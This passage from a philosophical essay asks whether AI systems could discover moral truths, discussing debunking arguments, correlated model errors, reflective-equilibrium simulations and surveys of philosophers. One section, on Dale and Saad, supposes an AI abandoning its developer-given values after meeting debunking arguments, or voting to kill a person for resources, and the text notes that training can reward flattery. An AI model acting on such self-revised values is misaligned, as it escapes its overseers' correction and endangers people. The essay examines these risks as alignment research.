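Training might play the role for AI that natural selection played for us. Selection kept tendencies that helped our ancestors reproduce, and training keeps whatever helps a model predict text and earn rewards. A debunker can then argue that we can explain why a model calls lying wrong from its training text and what its developers rewarded, without assuming that lying really is wrong.

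In one respect, this argument has better evidence than the argument about evolution. Street could only imagine how people would think if they had evolved to behave like lions, but researchers can retrain the same model on different examples and see its opinions change, as Liu and colleagues did.

A realist could reply that human graders give AI training a connection to moral truth that natural selection lacked. Graders have views about right and wrong, and if they reward answers because those answers are right, moral truth plays a part in training.

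This reply works only to the extent that the graders know what is right. A debunker who thinks evolution distorted human intuitions will think it distorted the graders' intuitions too. Graders can pass on moral knowledge if humans already have it, but their ratings aren't evidence that humans do.

Graders may not pass on even the moral knowledge they have. Sekatskaya (2026) points out in *Against Coercion* that they are usually not experts in ethics and may prefer an answer because it is neatly formatted or sounds confident. Many of their choices also carry little moral information. Bhatia and colleagues found that in standard sets of ratings, the preferred and rejected answers usually take much the same stance, so training on the ratings rarely changes a model's values.

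Using moral philosophers as graders would catch more bad arguments, but their intuitions have the same evolutionary origin as everyone else's. Human text and human graders both bring evolved intuitions into a model's training, and the rewards can add new faults, such as a habit of telling people what they want to hear. Anyone who accepts the debunking argument about humans should therefore be at least as doubtful about the moral judgments of present models.

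### Escape

Optimists hope that AI can avoid some of our defects. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't visualize it, and expects that a superintelligent AI would not. For example, someone who thinks every bird matters equally might give $80 to save 2,000 birds but only $85 to save 200,000. An AI that did the multiplication would avoid this mistake, and we can call it a mistake without relying on a controversial moral premise.

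Kin bias is a harder case. An AI has no relatives, so it has no evolved motive to favour them. This frees it from a prejudice if parents have no special duties to their children, but may make it less able than we are to recognize such duties if they exist. Removing a distortion also isn't enough to reach the truth, because something must still guide the AI's beliefs towards the moral facts.

Developers might be able to steer an AI toward moral truths. Bentham's Bulldog observes that people acquired some philosophical ability even though evolution never selected them for it, and that developers could train an AI for it directly. This argument has force for anyone who thinks that humans know some philosophical truths. Developers could certainly train an AI to avoid fallacies and vague definitions, but to improve its basic moral premises, they would need some way to tell good ones from bad ones.

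Lu compares an AI that might one day have its own ethics, rather than its designers', to the Go program AlphaGo. AlphaGo first learned from human games. Later versions learned by playing against themselves and found strategies that professionals went on to study. But the rules of Go determine who wins each game, so the program could learn which strategies worked. An AI that debated ethics with itself a million times would have no such result to learn from, so it could end up with a morality that owed little to humans but was still wrong.

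Zgliczyński-Cuber (2025), in *The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis*, suggests that AI might discover moral patterns that human biases hide. To qualify as a discovery, a pattern would have to appear in different cultures, be coherent, apply to new situations and remain stable over time. Favouring one's own group over outsiders would do well on all four criteria, so the criteria seem better suited to discovering what human moralities have in common than what is right.

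An AI could most plausibly escape mistakes that people would recognize by their own standards, such as the one about the birds. Whether it could escape mistakes in basic premises depends on whether FitzPatrick is right that general reasoning can grasp moral truths.

### What an AI might do with a debunking argument

An AI could also come across debunking arguments and change its own values in response. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, the philosophers Dale and Saad (2024) ask what this would mean for alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on appropriate values. They don't assume that debunking arguments are sound, since an unsound argument might persuade an AI too.

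Debunking arguments make it harder to choose which values to give an AI. Developers could aim for what people prefer, for the result of a vote or for a principle such as benefiting all sentient beings, but evolution may have distorted the judgments behind each choice. Dale and Saad argue that telling the AI to follow whatever moral theory is true may not avoid the problem, because if all our values are hopelessly mistaken, our judgment that this is the right instruction may be mistaken too. They consider debunking arguments this sweeping the least plausible kind, but narrower ones could still matter. For example, if people want to exclude digital minds from a vote only because evolution prepared humans to cooperate with one another, that would cast doubt on the exclusion.

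Even if developers choose well, the AI may not keep the values they give it. Developers could try to hide debunking arguments from it, but a capable AI would probably find them online or work them out itself. It might also infer that people hid the arguments because those arguments justified changing its values. Training an AI to accept only good debunking arguments is also risky. It might learn to reject prejudice against animals as a product of tribalism, and then reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason.

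The AI could also apply the argument to its own training. It would know that humans chose its initial values, that natural selection shaped those humans, and that people often influence one another's values in ways that have nothing to do with truth. Dale and Saad compare this to a religious or political upbringing that backfires because the child comes to think the parents knew less than they claimed, or pushed too hard.

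Rejecting these values would not give the AI a reason to adopt any particular others. An argument that undercuts the belief that killing people is wrong is not evidence that killing is permissible. Any new values would also be a product of the AI's training and open to the same doubt. A very intelligent AI should notice this and become uncertain rather than confidently adopt a new morality. However, an AI that is unsure whether killing is wrong could still be dangerous.

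Dale and Saad conclude that it is better for an AI to change its values too little in response to debunking arguments than too much. A bad response could make a safe AI dangerous, and a correct response would not fix an AI that was already dangerous. This policy makes sense for safety, but it could slow moral progress. If people's moral views about hens are badly wrong, a cautious AI will keep those views until its overseers correct it, and the overseers may hold the same views.

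They also propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. In their example, developers train three copies of GPT-4 to reason as a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common-sense morality. The three receive fabricated evidence that people think early death is bad only because of evolution. They then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against prevents it. They reason that an argument that misleads one member probably won't mislead them all. But three copies of one model may share the same weaknesses even if they are trained to reason differently.

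### What agreement among AIs would show

The same difficulty arises when agreement among AIs is treated as a sign of truth. The forum post *could we find evidence for moral realism* suggests that if AIs built in different ways all concluded that eating animals is bad, their agreement would be some evidence that it is bad and that moral truths exist. The strength of that evidence would depend on how independently the AIs reached their conclusions.

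Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no moral question. Each is right 70% of the time, and we start out thinking that the two answers are equally likely. If the judges are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.7³, or 0.343, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.3³, or 0.027. When they agree, the probability that they are right is therefore:

0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 0.93

If the three are copies of one judge, they always agree, and they are still right only 70% of the time.

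The calculation depends on the assumption that each judge does better than chance, which the reliability challenge puts in doubt. If each were right only half the time, the probability that their shared answer was correct would stay at 50%, however many agreed. A thousand independent judges of that kind would almost never all agree, so if a thousand AIs did, we would look for a common cause, which might be moral truth or might be something in their training.

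Existing models are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and scored them against the majority answer of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that independence would predict. Kohli estimates how many independent votes such a panel is worth with a standard formula:

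effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6.

This would make a large difference in the moral example. Nine independent judges who agreed would be right about 99.95% of the time, but two who agreed would be right only about 84% of the time. With real moral questions, we couldn't calculate the correlation, because we would need to know the right answers to tell when the judges were wrong.

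Other studies have found similar overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one test, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so we can't assume that more intelligent systems will be more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

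Overlapping training text is a likely cause. Many developers use the same large collections of web pages, as *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) notes, and similar training methods. If the assumption that fish can't suffer appears in thousands of those pages, each model is likely to pick it up, just as newspapers that reprint the same agency report repeat its mistakes. Developers also train some models on the output of other models. Liu and colleagues found that this can pass on a model's opinions even when the training examples contain no explicit questions about opinions.

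A commenter on the forum post argues that the real evidence would be the AIs' reasoning, not their agreement. That seems right if people can follow the reasoning and accept its premises. But if the reasoning rests on a premise that seems obvious to the AIs and not to us, we still have to decide how far to trust them.

### A test without human moral text

A cleaner test would use several systems that had never learned from human moral writing. Researchers could remove moral content from the training text, or train each system in a different simulated world with no human text. They would then ask the systems whether, for example, suffering matters regardless of who feels it. If the systems agreed that it does, they could not have copied the answer from humans.

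It would be very hard to remove all the moral content from an AI's training data. A news story that calls a killing a murder contains a moral judgment, and so does a recipe that recommends a humane way to kill a lobster. Dale and Saad expect similar trouble for anyone who tries to remove the premises of debunking arguments. If researchers succeeded, the systems might have no concept of moral wrongness and so could not understand moral questions. Teaching them the concept with examples such as theft and torture would bring human judgments back in.

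The systems might instead develop their own word that researchers could translate as "right". But if the researchers translated it this way because the systems applied it to kindness and honesty, it would be no surprise that the systems considered kindness and honesty right.

Agreement could also arise because some rules are useful to almost everyone. Sekatskaya compares this to convergent evolution, in which sharks and dolphins separately evolved streamlined bodies. Systems that need one another's help might all adopt rules against breaking promises or killing their partners, even if there were no moral truths. Agreement about creatures that can neither help nor retaliate would be stronger evidence of moral truths, because the benefits of cooperation would not explain it so easily. But even if systems from very different worlds all concluded that a hen's pain matters, they might have extended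 a useful rule to hens because a simple rule is easier to apply than one with exceptions. The designers might also have unintentionally caused the agreement through the worlds and rewards they chose.

Disagreement among AI systems would also be difficult to interpret, because there might be no moral truths to find, or the systems might lack the insight or feelings needed to find them. But if they kept disagreeing about basic premises as they became more intelligent, this would count against the view that moral insight is part of a general ability to reason.

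## Computer models of reflective equilibrium

Whether very able reasoners would come to agree about ethics depends partly on how they revise their moral beliefs. Many philosophers, including Huemer, favour reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting judgments and principles to fit each other. People can do this for only a few beliefs at a time. Philosophers have recently written computer programs that run simplified versions of the method thousands of times, which gives some idea of what a far more thorough reasoner would achieve with it.

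### Adjusting judgments and principles

Nelson Goodman described the method in 1955, in a discussion of logic. Freivogel (2023), in *Virtuously Circular*, quotes his view that we change a rule if it permits an inference we refuse to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. Goodman admitted that this looks circular but called the circle "a virtuous one", because rules and inferences support each other once they agree. John Rawls later applied the method to ethics and named it reflective equilibrium.

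Suppose a woman believes that lying is always wrong, but also that she should lie to a violent man who asks where his wife is hiding. She narrows her principle to lies told to people who are entitled to the truth. She then remembers falsely telling a buyer that her car had never been in an accident. She had thought this was harmless, but it is wrong under the new principle, and she can find no exception that she would also allow other sellers. So she keeps the principle and gives up her judgment about the sale.

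Rawls wanted people to start only from what he called considered judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, people make these when they are reasonably well informed, are not scared or upset, and don't stand to gain or lose from the answer. The woman's view about her car would fail the last condition.

An equilibrium is narrow if it includes only moral judgments and principles. A wide equilibrium must also fit background theories, such as what psychologists have found about how lies affect trust. A more intelligent reasoner would have an obvious advantage in reaching a wide equilibrium, because it could consider many more of these theories.

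### A version that a computer can run

In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned the method into a computer program. The program uses a fixed list of sentences and their negations, and a fixed set of arguments that determine which sentences follow from which. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept. These commitments can't include both a sentence and its negation, but they can conflict indirectly. A theory is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles, and its content is everything that follows from them.

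The program gives each combination of commitments and theory a score, Z:

Z = (weight₁ × account) + (weight₂ × systematicity) + (weight₃ × faithfulness)

The three weights add up to 1. Account measures how well the theory matches the commitments, systematicity measures how much the theory implies with how few principles, and faithfulness measures how far the person has kept to his or her initial commitments. Each has a maximum of 1:

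account = 1 − (D/N)²

systematicity = 1 − ((k − 1)/m)²

faithfulness = 1 − (E/N)²

N is the number of sentences on the list, counting a sentence and its negation as one. D is a penalty for mismatches. It rises by 1 for each commitment the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each sentence the theory implies but the person has no view on. The theory has k principles and m sentences in its content. E is the number of initial commitments the person has dropped or reversed.

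The program first holds the commitments fixed and chooses the theory that gives the highest score. It then holds that theory fixed and chooses the commitments that give the highest score. It repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. When several options tie for the best score, it keeps the current one if it is among them and otherwise picks at random. No step lowers the score and the number of combinations is finite, so the program always stops.

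Beisbart and colleagues call the result a full equilibrium if no other combination has a higher score and the commitments match the theory's content exactly.

### Two people who disagree about fish

In a small example, Ann thinks it is wrong to cause hens or fish severe pain to make food slightly cheaper, but fine to do this to lobsters. The list contains these three judgments and two general principles, that it is wrong to do this to any animal and that it is fine to do it to any animal, so N is 5. The weights are the ones Beisbart and colleagues used for their own examples, 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness.

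The program first looks for a theory. The principle that protects every animal contradicts Ann's view about lobsters, which adds 1 to D. It also implies two sentences on which she has no view yet, the principle itself and the denial of its rival, which add 0.3 each. D is 1.6, so account is 1 − (1.6/5)², or about 0.898. Systematicity is 1 because there is only one principle, and faithfulness is 1 because Ann hasn't changed any judgments:

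(0.35 × 0.898) + (0.55 × 1) + (0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.964

Ann could instead treat her three judgments as three separate principles. They would fit her commitments better, with an account score of 0.986, but systematicity would fall to 0.84 and the total to 0.907. No theory has a higher total than the principle that protects every animal, which scores 0.964, so the program selects that principle.

The model then updates Ann's commitments. If she accepts the principle but keeps her exception for lobsters, the score is 0.986. If she gives up the exception, faithfulness falls to 0.96, but account rises to 1 and the total score rises to 0.996. She therefore concludes that doing this to lobsters is also wrong, and another round changes nothing.

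Ben agrees with Ann about hens and lobsters but thinks it is fine to treat fish this way. He therefore approves in two cases and objects in one, the reverse of Ann, so the program gives him the opposite principle and he gives up his objection about hens. His final score is also 0.996. Ann and Ben at first disagreed only about fish and now disagree about all three animals. Neither has made a logical mistake, and a search of every possible combination would find no higher score for either of them.

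A real Ben might be so sure about hens that he would reject any principle that allowed people to hurt them. The program doesn't model this, because it treats all commitments as equally strong. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and say it would be easy to remove. But the strength of Ben's convictions would then be one more thing he brought to the process, and someone else could be just as sure about lobsters.

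### Whether different starting points lead to the same view

Freivogel used the program to test how often people like Ann and Ben would agree. He generated 13,000 random networks of seven sentences and ran the program from two random starting points in each. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 77% led to only one, while the rest could lead to several, depending on how the program broke ties. In 2,444 networks, both starting points led to exactly one full equilibrium, but they led to the same one in only 27% of those networks.

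The method did bring views closer together. Two views are compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. Among the pairs that reached full equilibria, 7% were compatible at the start and 31% at the end. Freivogel also tried all 2,186 possible starting points in each of 30 other networks. In a typical network, 870 of them reached a full equilibrium, and these led to only 22 different views. So the method rules out a great deal. However, for every sentence in all 30 networks, at least one starting point led to accepting it and at least one other led to rejecting it.

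The sentences in these networks had no meaning, so there was no truth about them to discover. Agreement increased anyway, probably because few theories imply a lot with few principles, and the program prefers those that do. If two AIs' moral views converged as they reflected, their shared preference for simple theories could be the reason.

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) used a different model and found less agreement. Ten simulated people each look for a rule that sorts 32 cases into those it covers and those it doesn't. Each case has five yes-or-no features. If the cases were promises, one feature might be whether the person promised freely and another whether anyone had deceived them. A rule consists of a central case and a limit on how much other cases may differ from it and still be covered.

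These simulated people consider one case at a time, and they have intuitions about how to classify some of the cases. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, they can change the central case or the limit, ignore the intuition, or come back to the case later. Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the model so that each person reaches an equilibrium. But unless the ten people started with a lot in common, they reached nearly ten different equilibria on average.

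Even people who started with the same rule and intuitions, and considered the cases in the same order, could end up with different rules because they resolved conflicts differently. Having more intuitions led to more disagreement because there were more conflicts to resolve. The group came close to a shared equilibrium only when its members had the same starting rule, strategies, ranking of features, number of intuitions and order of cases.

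Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried arranging the intuitions around one necessary feature, as if a promise had to be freely made to be binding. This is the closest their model comes to giving people a fact to discover. This arrangement helped when few cases came with intuitions, but made no noticeable difference when more than about a tenth of them did.

Real people can reverse an earlier verdict or discuss it with others, but the people in this model can't. Baumgaertner and Lassiter expect discussion to produce more agreement. A highly intelligent reasoner could also consider the cases in every possible order, so that its conclusions didn't depend on which came first. That would remove one cause of disagreement, but Ann and Ben disagree even though the program considers all their judgments at once.

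### Why coherence doesn't guarantee truth

Ann's final beliefs fit together perfectly, and so do Ben's, but at most one of them is right about fish. Coherence therefore can't be enough for truth. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003 that no measure of coherence can even guarantee that more coherent beliefs are more likely to be true.

They considered independent witnesses who each report one claim. Let x be the probability that a witness makes the report if the claim is false, divided by the probability if it is true. A smaller x means a more reliable witness. For three equally reliable witnesses, the probability that all three claims are true, given the reports, is:

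a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

Here a₀ is the probability, before anyone reports, that none of the claims is false, a₁ that exactly one is false, and so on.

Suppose two sets of three claims each have a 10% chance of being entirely true before the witnesses speak. Set A has a 30% chance of containing exactly one false claim and a 60% chance of containing three. Set B has a 20% chance of containing one false claim, a 60% chance of two and a 10% chance of three. If the witnesses are twice as likely to report a claim when it is true as when it is false, x is 0.5, and the chance of being entirely true rises to 31% for set A and 28% for set B. If they are ten times as likely, x is 0.1, and set B is more likely than set A to be entirely true, at 79% compared with 77%.

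A measure of coherence depends on how the claims are related, not on how reliable the witnesses are. At some level of reliability, the set it ranks as less coherent is the more likely of the two to be true. Erik Olsson proved a similar result in 2005 for witnesses who either know the truth or are guessing.

Coherence can still be good evidence. If one witness to a burglary describes a red van and another describes a red van with a broken light, we rightly believe them more than we would either alone. But as with agreement among AIs, the witnesses must be at least partly reliable and not have copied each other. If x is 1, the probability stays at 10% however well the reports fit together.

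Moral intuitions might not meet either condition. The reliability challenge and McKay's argument about bad inputs both cast doubt on whether these intuitions are even partly reliable. A person's intuitions are also far from independent, since they all come from the same upbringing and culture.

Reflective equilibrium adds a difficulty, because it changes the reports. Ann's judgment about lobsters agrees with her principle only because she revised the judgment to fit. A detective who persuaded a witness to change her story could not count the new story as support for his theory. The support for Ann's principle comes from how well it fitted her original judgments, and it fitted two out of three.

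### What more computing power would change

A more powerful reasoner would search more thoroughly. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, ran four versions of the program on lists of six to nine sentences. Two versions compared every possible theory, and then every possible set of commitments, before each change. The other two could change their view on only one sentence at a time, as a person might. Their chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points* reports that, with the original scoring formula, 76% of the views the thorough version settled on had the highest possible score, compared with 33% for the version that took small steps. The gap widened as the lists grew.

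Even the thorough version can miss the best view, because it never changes theory and commitments together. Suppose we give account a weight of 0.8 in Ann's case and the other two 0.1 each. The program now adopts her three judgments as separate principles and stops at a score of 0.984. She would score 0.996 if she accepted the principle that protects every animal and also changed her mind about lobsters. Either change alone would lower her score, so the program makes neither. A reasoner that compared whole systems of belief would find the better one.

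Real moral questions involve far more than five sentences. According to the *Summary* of Freivogel and Cacean's report, a reconstruction of a well-known philosophy paper about runaway trolleys has 25 sentences. A person can accept each one, reject it or have no view on it, which gives 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, possible sets of commitments. A computer that checked a billion a second would need about 14 minutes for a single step. With 100 sentences it would need much longer than the age of the universe, so even an extremely powerful AI would have to be good at guessing which changes are worth trying.

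Intelligence may help most with thinking of new sentences and arguments, which people have to do for themselves but these programs do not. A better reasoner could notice a conflict between two beliefs that everyone else had missed, or propose a principle that nobody had considered. For example, a principle that protects only animals with backbones would fit all three of Ann's original judgments. If it had been on the list, she would have kept her view about lobsters. Greater intelligence could therefore change the outcome of reflection, although Ann might reasonably ask why a backbone should matter.

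More computing would not always produce a single answer. In their chapter *General Ensemble Properties*, Freivogel and Cacean report that 58% of their set-ups had more than one view with the highest possible score. A perfect search would find all of these views but provide no basis for choosing between them. Giving less weight to the initial commitments didn't solve the problem, because the best views then tended to be further apart.

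The weights also need a justification. If account has a weight of 0.6, systematicity 0.05 and faithfulness 0.35, the best view for Ann keeps all three of her original judgments and rejects both general principles. Ross, who recognized several basic duties, might prefer weights like these. Someone who expects morality to follow from one principle would give systematicity more weight. Their disagreement is partly about what morality is like, and running the program faster would not settle it. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method requires particular weights, whether they depend on the topic, or whether each person may choose.

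### Whether anyone has a better method

Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that every other method has the same limitations. Michael DePaul, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls reflective equilibrium "the only rational game in town for the moral theorist", and T. M. Scanlon calls it the only defensible method. Philosophers who distrust judgments about particular cases may try to rely on abstract principles instead, but they still have to decide which principles seem true and which consequences they are willing to accept. A sceptic who tells us to give up all our moral beliefs needs premises too, and we have to ask whether those premises are more plausible than the belief that torture is wrong.

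This is a strong reply to anyone who proposes a different way of doing moral philosophy, but a weaker reason to expect the method to reach the truth, because the best available method can still be a bad one. A doctor in 1348 who followed the best medical books would have cured few people of plague. Scientists also adjust their theories and data to each other, but new observations can correct them, and moral intuitions have no such outside check.

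Some defenders therefore rely on more than coherence. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* argues that the method combines coherence with starting judgments that have some credibility of their own, even though any of them could be mistaken. If that is right, moral intuitions meet at least one of the conditions under which coherence is evidence of truth, and we could expect a reasoner that applied the method more thoroughly to know more. But the method doesn't show that the starting judgments are credible. If Ann trusts hers, she has good reason to trust an AI that works out their consequences better than she can, but Ben has the same reason to trust an AI that starts from his.

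## Surveys of moral philosophers and predictions of agreement

Moral philosophers adjusted their principles and judgments to fit each other long before anyone wrote a program to do it. They also answer one another's objections, which Ann and Ben never had to do. If careful reflection leads to moral truth, we might expect philosophers to have converged more than Ann and Ben did.

### What philosophers believe

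In autumn 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, to take the online PhilPapers Survey, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Respondents could accept a view or lean towards it, and the published shares combine the two. They could also endorse several answers to a question, so the shares sometimes add up to more than 100%.

Of the philosophers surveyed, 62% supported moral realism and 26% supported anti-realism. About 1,000 people also answered a more detailed question. Of these, 27% favoured non-naturalism, the form of realism that makes moral knowledge hardest to explain, and 32% favoured a naturalist form. Another 21% chose constructivism, on which moral truth depends in some way on the standpoint of those who make moral judgments.

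The respondents were more evenly divided about what morality requires. Virtue ethics, which starts from what a person of good character would do, had 37% support. Deontology, which says that some duties hold even when breaking them would do more good, had 32%, and consequentialism, which judges conduct by its results, had 31%. If exactly one of these theories is correct, at least 63% of the respondents did not endorse it.

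In the trolley cases, 63% would divert the trolley towards one person to save five and 13% would not, while 22% would push a man off a bridge to save five and 56% would not. Respondents also split over eating animals, which 48% thought permissible in ordinary circumstances, while 45% thought people should be vegetarian or vegan. They agreed more about some public controversies. For example, 82% considered abortion in the first three months permissible, and 75% considered capital punishment impermissible.

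Bourget and Chalmers had run a similar survey in 2009. To measure change, they compared about 100 leading departments in each year and counted only people who endorsed a single answer:

| Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 56.4% | 59.9% |
| Moral anti-realism | 27.7% | 25.8% |
| Deontology | 25.9% | 22.5% |
| Consequentialism | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2% | 18.2% |
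| Divert the trolley | 68.2% | 66.2% |
| Don't divert it | 7.6% | 11.9% |

None of the three moral theories gained support. The small rise in acceptance of realism could be due to who replied, since about 47% of those invited took part in 2009 but only 27% of the comparable group did in 2020. Philosophers who answered both times mostly kept their views, although the share who would divert the trolley fell from 75% to 67%.

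A survey like this shows what philosophers think, but not whether they are right. Bourget and Chalmers note that such a survey could guide us to the truth only if philosophy tends to converge on the truth, and they don't claim that it does. Even agreement among specialists can mislead. Leaving aside those who gave other answers, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Studying the arguments may lead people to believe, or believers may be more likely to choose the subject. Similarly, people who think there are moral truths to discover may be more likely to become moral philosophers.

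Some answers also depended on the order in which the cases were presented, which has nothing to do with whether the answers are true. Among those who gave a definite answer about diverting the trolley, 89% said they would do it if they saw that case first, compared with 78% if they saw the footbridge case first.

### The argument from disagreement

In *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement* (National Humanities Center, 2010), the philosopher Brian Leiter develops a sceptical argument he finds in Nietzsche. Kantians and utilitarians have been refining their theories for over two hundred years, and Aristotelians for much longer. They know one another's arguments, yet lifelong Kantians don't become utilitarians, or vice versa. Leiter thinks the best explanation is that there are no moral facts to discover. In his view, clever people can build an impressive case for almost any moral theory,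 and each case appeals to those whose psychological needs it meets.

A sceptic about moral knowledge needs only the weaker conclusion that philosophical reflection does not reliably lead to moral truth, which is compatible with realism. Moral philosophers are able and well informed, and they have spent years thinking about ethics. If such reflection were reliable, most of them would by now accept the same basic principles, but they don't. This gives reason to doubt that an AI could learn which principles are true by doing more of what philosophers do.

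Realists reply that other factors could be preventing agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) lists several, including factual error and self-interest. Leiter finds it hard to believe that such failings explain disagreement among people who have spent their lives thinking about ethics, some of whom were rich enough not to worry about whether others liked their conclusions. But philosophers have interests too. Many eat meat and so have an interest in its being permissible, and someone who has defended a theory for thirty years has a reason to overlook its flaws. Still, it is hard to see how self-interest would make one person a Kantian and another a utilitarian, since both theories require sacrifices.

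Another reply, which Parfit suggested in 1984, is that people have pursued moral philosophy without religious constraints for only a short time, so it is reasonable to hope for the kind of agreement that science has reached. Physics also progressed slowly for many centuries, but it sped up partly because people learned to test their theories by experiment, and moral philosophers have not found anything comparable.

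Ralph Wedgwood, replying to Leiter, argues that the disagreement is less serious than it looks. A philosopher who considers three theories might give two of them a 30% chance each of being true and the third 40%. She could spend her career defending the third while thinking it probably false. Wedgwood adds that nearly all philosophers accept that people should normally keep promises, help those in need and refrain from torture. In his view, supporters of different theories disagree about almost no concrete cases except the strange ones about trolleys.

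The first point is good. If most philosophers hold their theories tentatively, their disagreement is more a sign of a hard question than of a faulty method. The second is less convincing. Philosophers divide almost evenly over eating animals, a decision most people make every day. The cases where nearly everyone agrees are also poor evidence of insight, because upbringing and evolution could explain that agreement equally well.

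Enoch points out in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism* that realists claim only that some moral truths are objective. There might be an objective answer about torturing people for fun even if there is none about the footbridge case. This protects realism by conceding that some of the disputed questions a more intelligent thinker was supposed to answer may have no objective answer.

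Prabhpal Singh objects that the argument undermines itself. Philosophers also disagree about whether moral facts exist, so if expert disagreement shows that there is no fact of the matter, there is no fact about that either, and anti-realism isn't true. Leiter answers that philosophers have only recently begun to debate what their disagreement implies, and that professional moral philosophers have an obvious motive to resist his conclusion. The weaker argument, about reliability, is less vulnerable to Singh's objection, because a sceptic can accept that philosophical reflection is unreliable about most large questions, including this one, and still hold the sceptical view with modest confidence.

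### Philosophy and the sciences

Philosophers disagree this much outside ethics too. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), Chalmers reviews the 30 questions in the 2009 survey. Only one view, that there is an external world and scepticism about it is mistaken, had more than 80% support. On 23 of the questions, the most popular view had less than 60%.

Chalmers compares this record with that of mathematics. In 1900 David Hilbert published a list of 23 unsolved problems, and by 2014 mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved another seven. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912, and philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of its problems.

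The immediate reason, according to Chalmers, is that philosophers can nearly always reject an opponent's premises without giving up much. Someone who hears that caging hens is wrong because it causes great suffering for a small benefit can reply that a hen's suffering counts for very little. Other philosophers may find this implausible, but they will still take the person seriously. Chemists would soon stop taking a colleague seriously who denied a result that a hundred laboratories had confirmed. Philosophical arguments therefore tend to produce more sophisticated disagreement, in which each side learns what else it must believe to keep its view.

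Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, compare moral disagreement with medical disagreement. If two dermatologists disagree about whether a mole is cancerous, a biopsy can settle the matter, but there is no comparable test when two supposed moral experts disagree, and so no straightforward way to tell which of them is the real expert.

Chalmers also considers deeper explanations. One is that objective truth leads people to agree, and that some parts of philosophy have no such truth. He has some sympathy with this view of ethics. But it can't explain all the disagreement, since philosophers also disagree about free will, the mind and whether moral realism is true. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) reports that some philosophers now deny that philosophical questions have true or false answers, or that finding the answers is a main goal of philosophy.

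The comparison with the rest of philosophy weakens Leiter's argument and strengthens the sceptic's. If philosophers of mind disagree as much as moral philosophers do, we don't need to suppose that moral facts in particular are missing. But if philosophical reflection seldom settles large questions, we have less reason to expect it to settle moral ones.

### Parfit's mountain

Parfit thought the main moral theories were much closer together than their defenders believed. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of three of them coincide, and he compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain on different sides.

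All three theories require everyone to follow certain principles. In Parfit's Kantian theory, these are the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept. In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, they are the ones that nobody could reasonably reject. In rule consequentialism, they are the ones that would make things go best if everyone accepted them.

Suppose the tide is rising around two rocks. One woman is stranded on the first and five people on the second, and a lifeboat can reach only one rock in time. If everyone accepted that rescuers should save the larger group, more people would survive in such cases. All six therefore have an impartial reason to choose that principle, meaning a reason that doesn't depend on who they are.

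The woman also has a strong personal reason to choose a principle that would save her. Parfit thinks she could rationally act on that reason, but could also rationally give up her life so that many others could live. So she could rationally choose the principle that saves the larger group. The five could not rationally choose one that saves the smaller group, because they would die and more people would die overall. The only principle that all six could rationally choose is therefore the one that makes things go best. If the same is true of other cases, the Kantian theory and rule consequentialism support the same principles.

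The last step of the argument concerns contractualism. For any other principle, there is someone who could not rationally choose it and so must have a strong objection to it. Parfit argues that this objection will be stronger than anyone's objection to the best principle. If so, nobody could reasonably reject the best principle, and all three theories agree.

Parfit's argument depends on it being at least rationally permissible for the woman to put the strangers first. But if her small daughter were on the rock instead, many people would deny that she could rationally choose a principle that lets the child drown. Philosophers have trouble agreeing on basic premises about reasons such as Parfit's.

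Critics also object that Parfit revised the theories until they agreed. Under Kant's own test, an act is wrong if the person could not will that everyone act on the policy behind it. Someone who rescues a drowning child only for a reward acts on a selfish policy that would fail this test, but the rescue isn't wrong. Parfit therefore dropped the reference to the person's policy. Scanlon's original theory let people object to a principle only on their own behalf, so the members of a group could not combine their objections. Parfit argued that Scanlon should drop this restriction.

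A defender can reply that these changes were improvements whether or not they brought the theories together. The case of the reward does seem to be a good reason to change Kant's test. But Parfit judged what counted as an improvement partly by his own intuitions. When one person revises three theories to match the same intuitions, their convergence is less surprising. A Kantian with different intuitions could have revised Kant in another direction.

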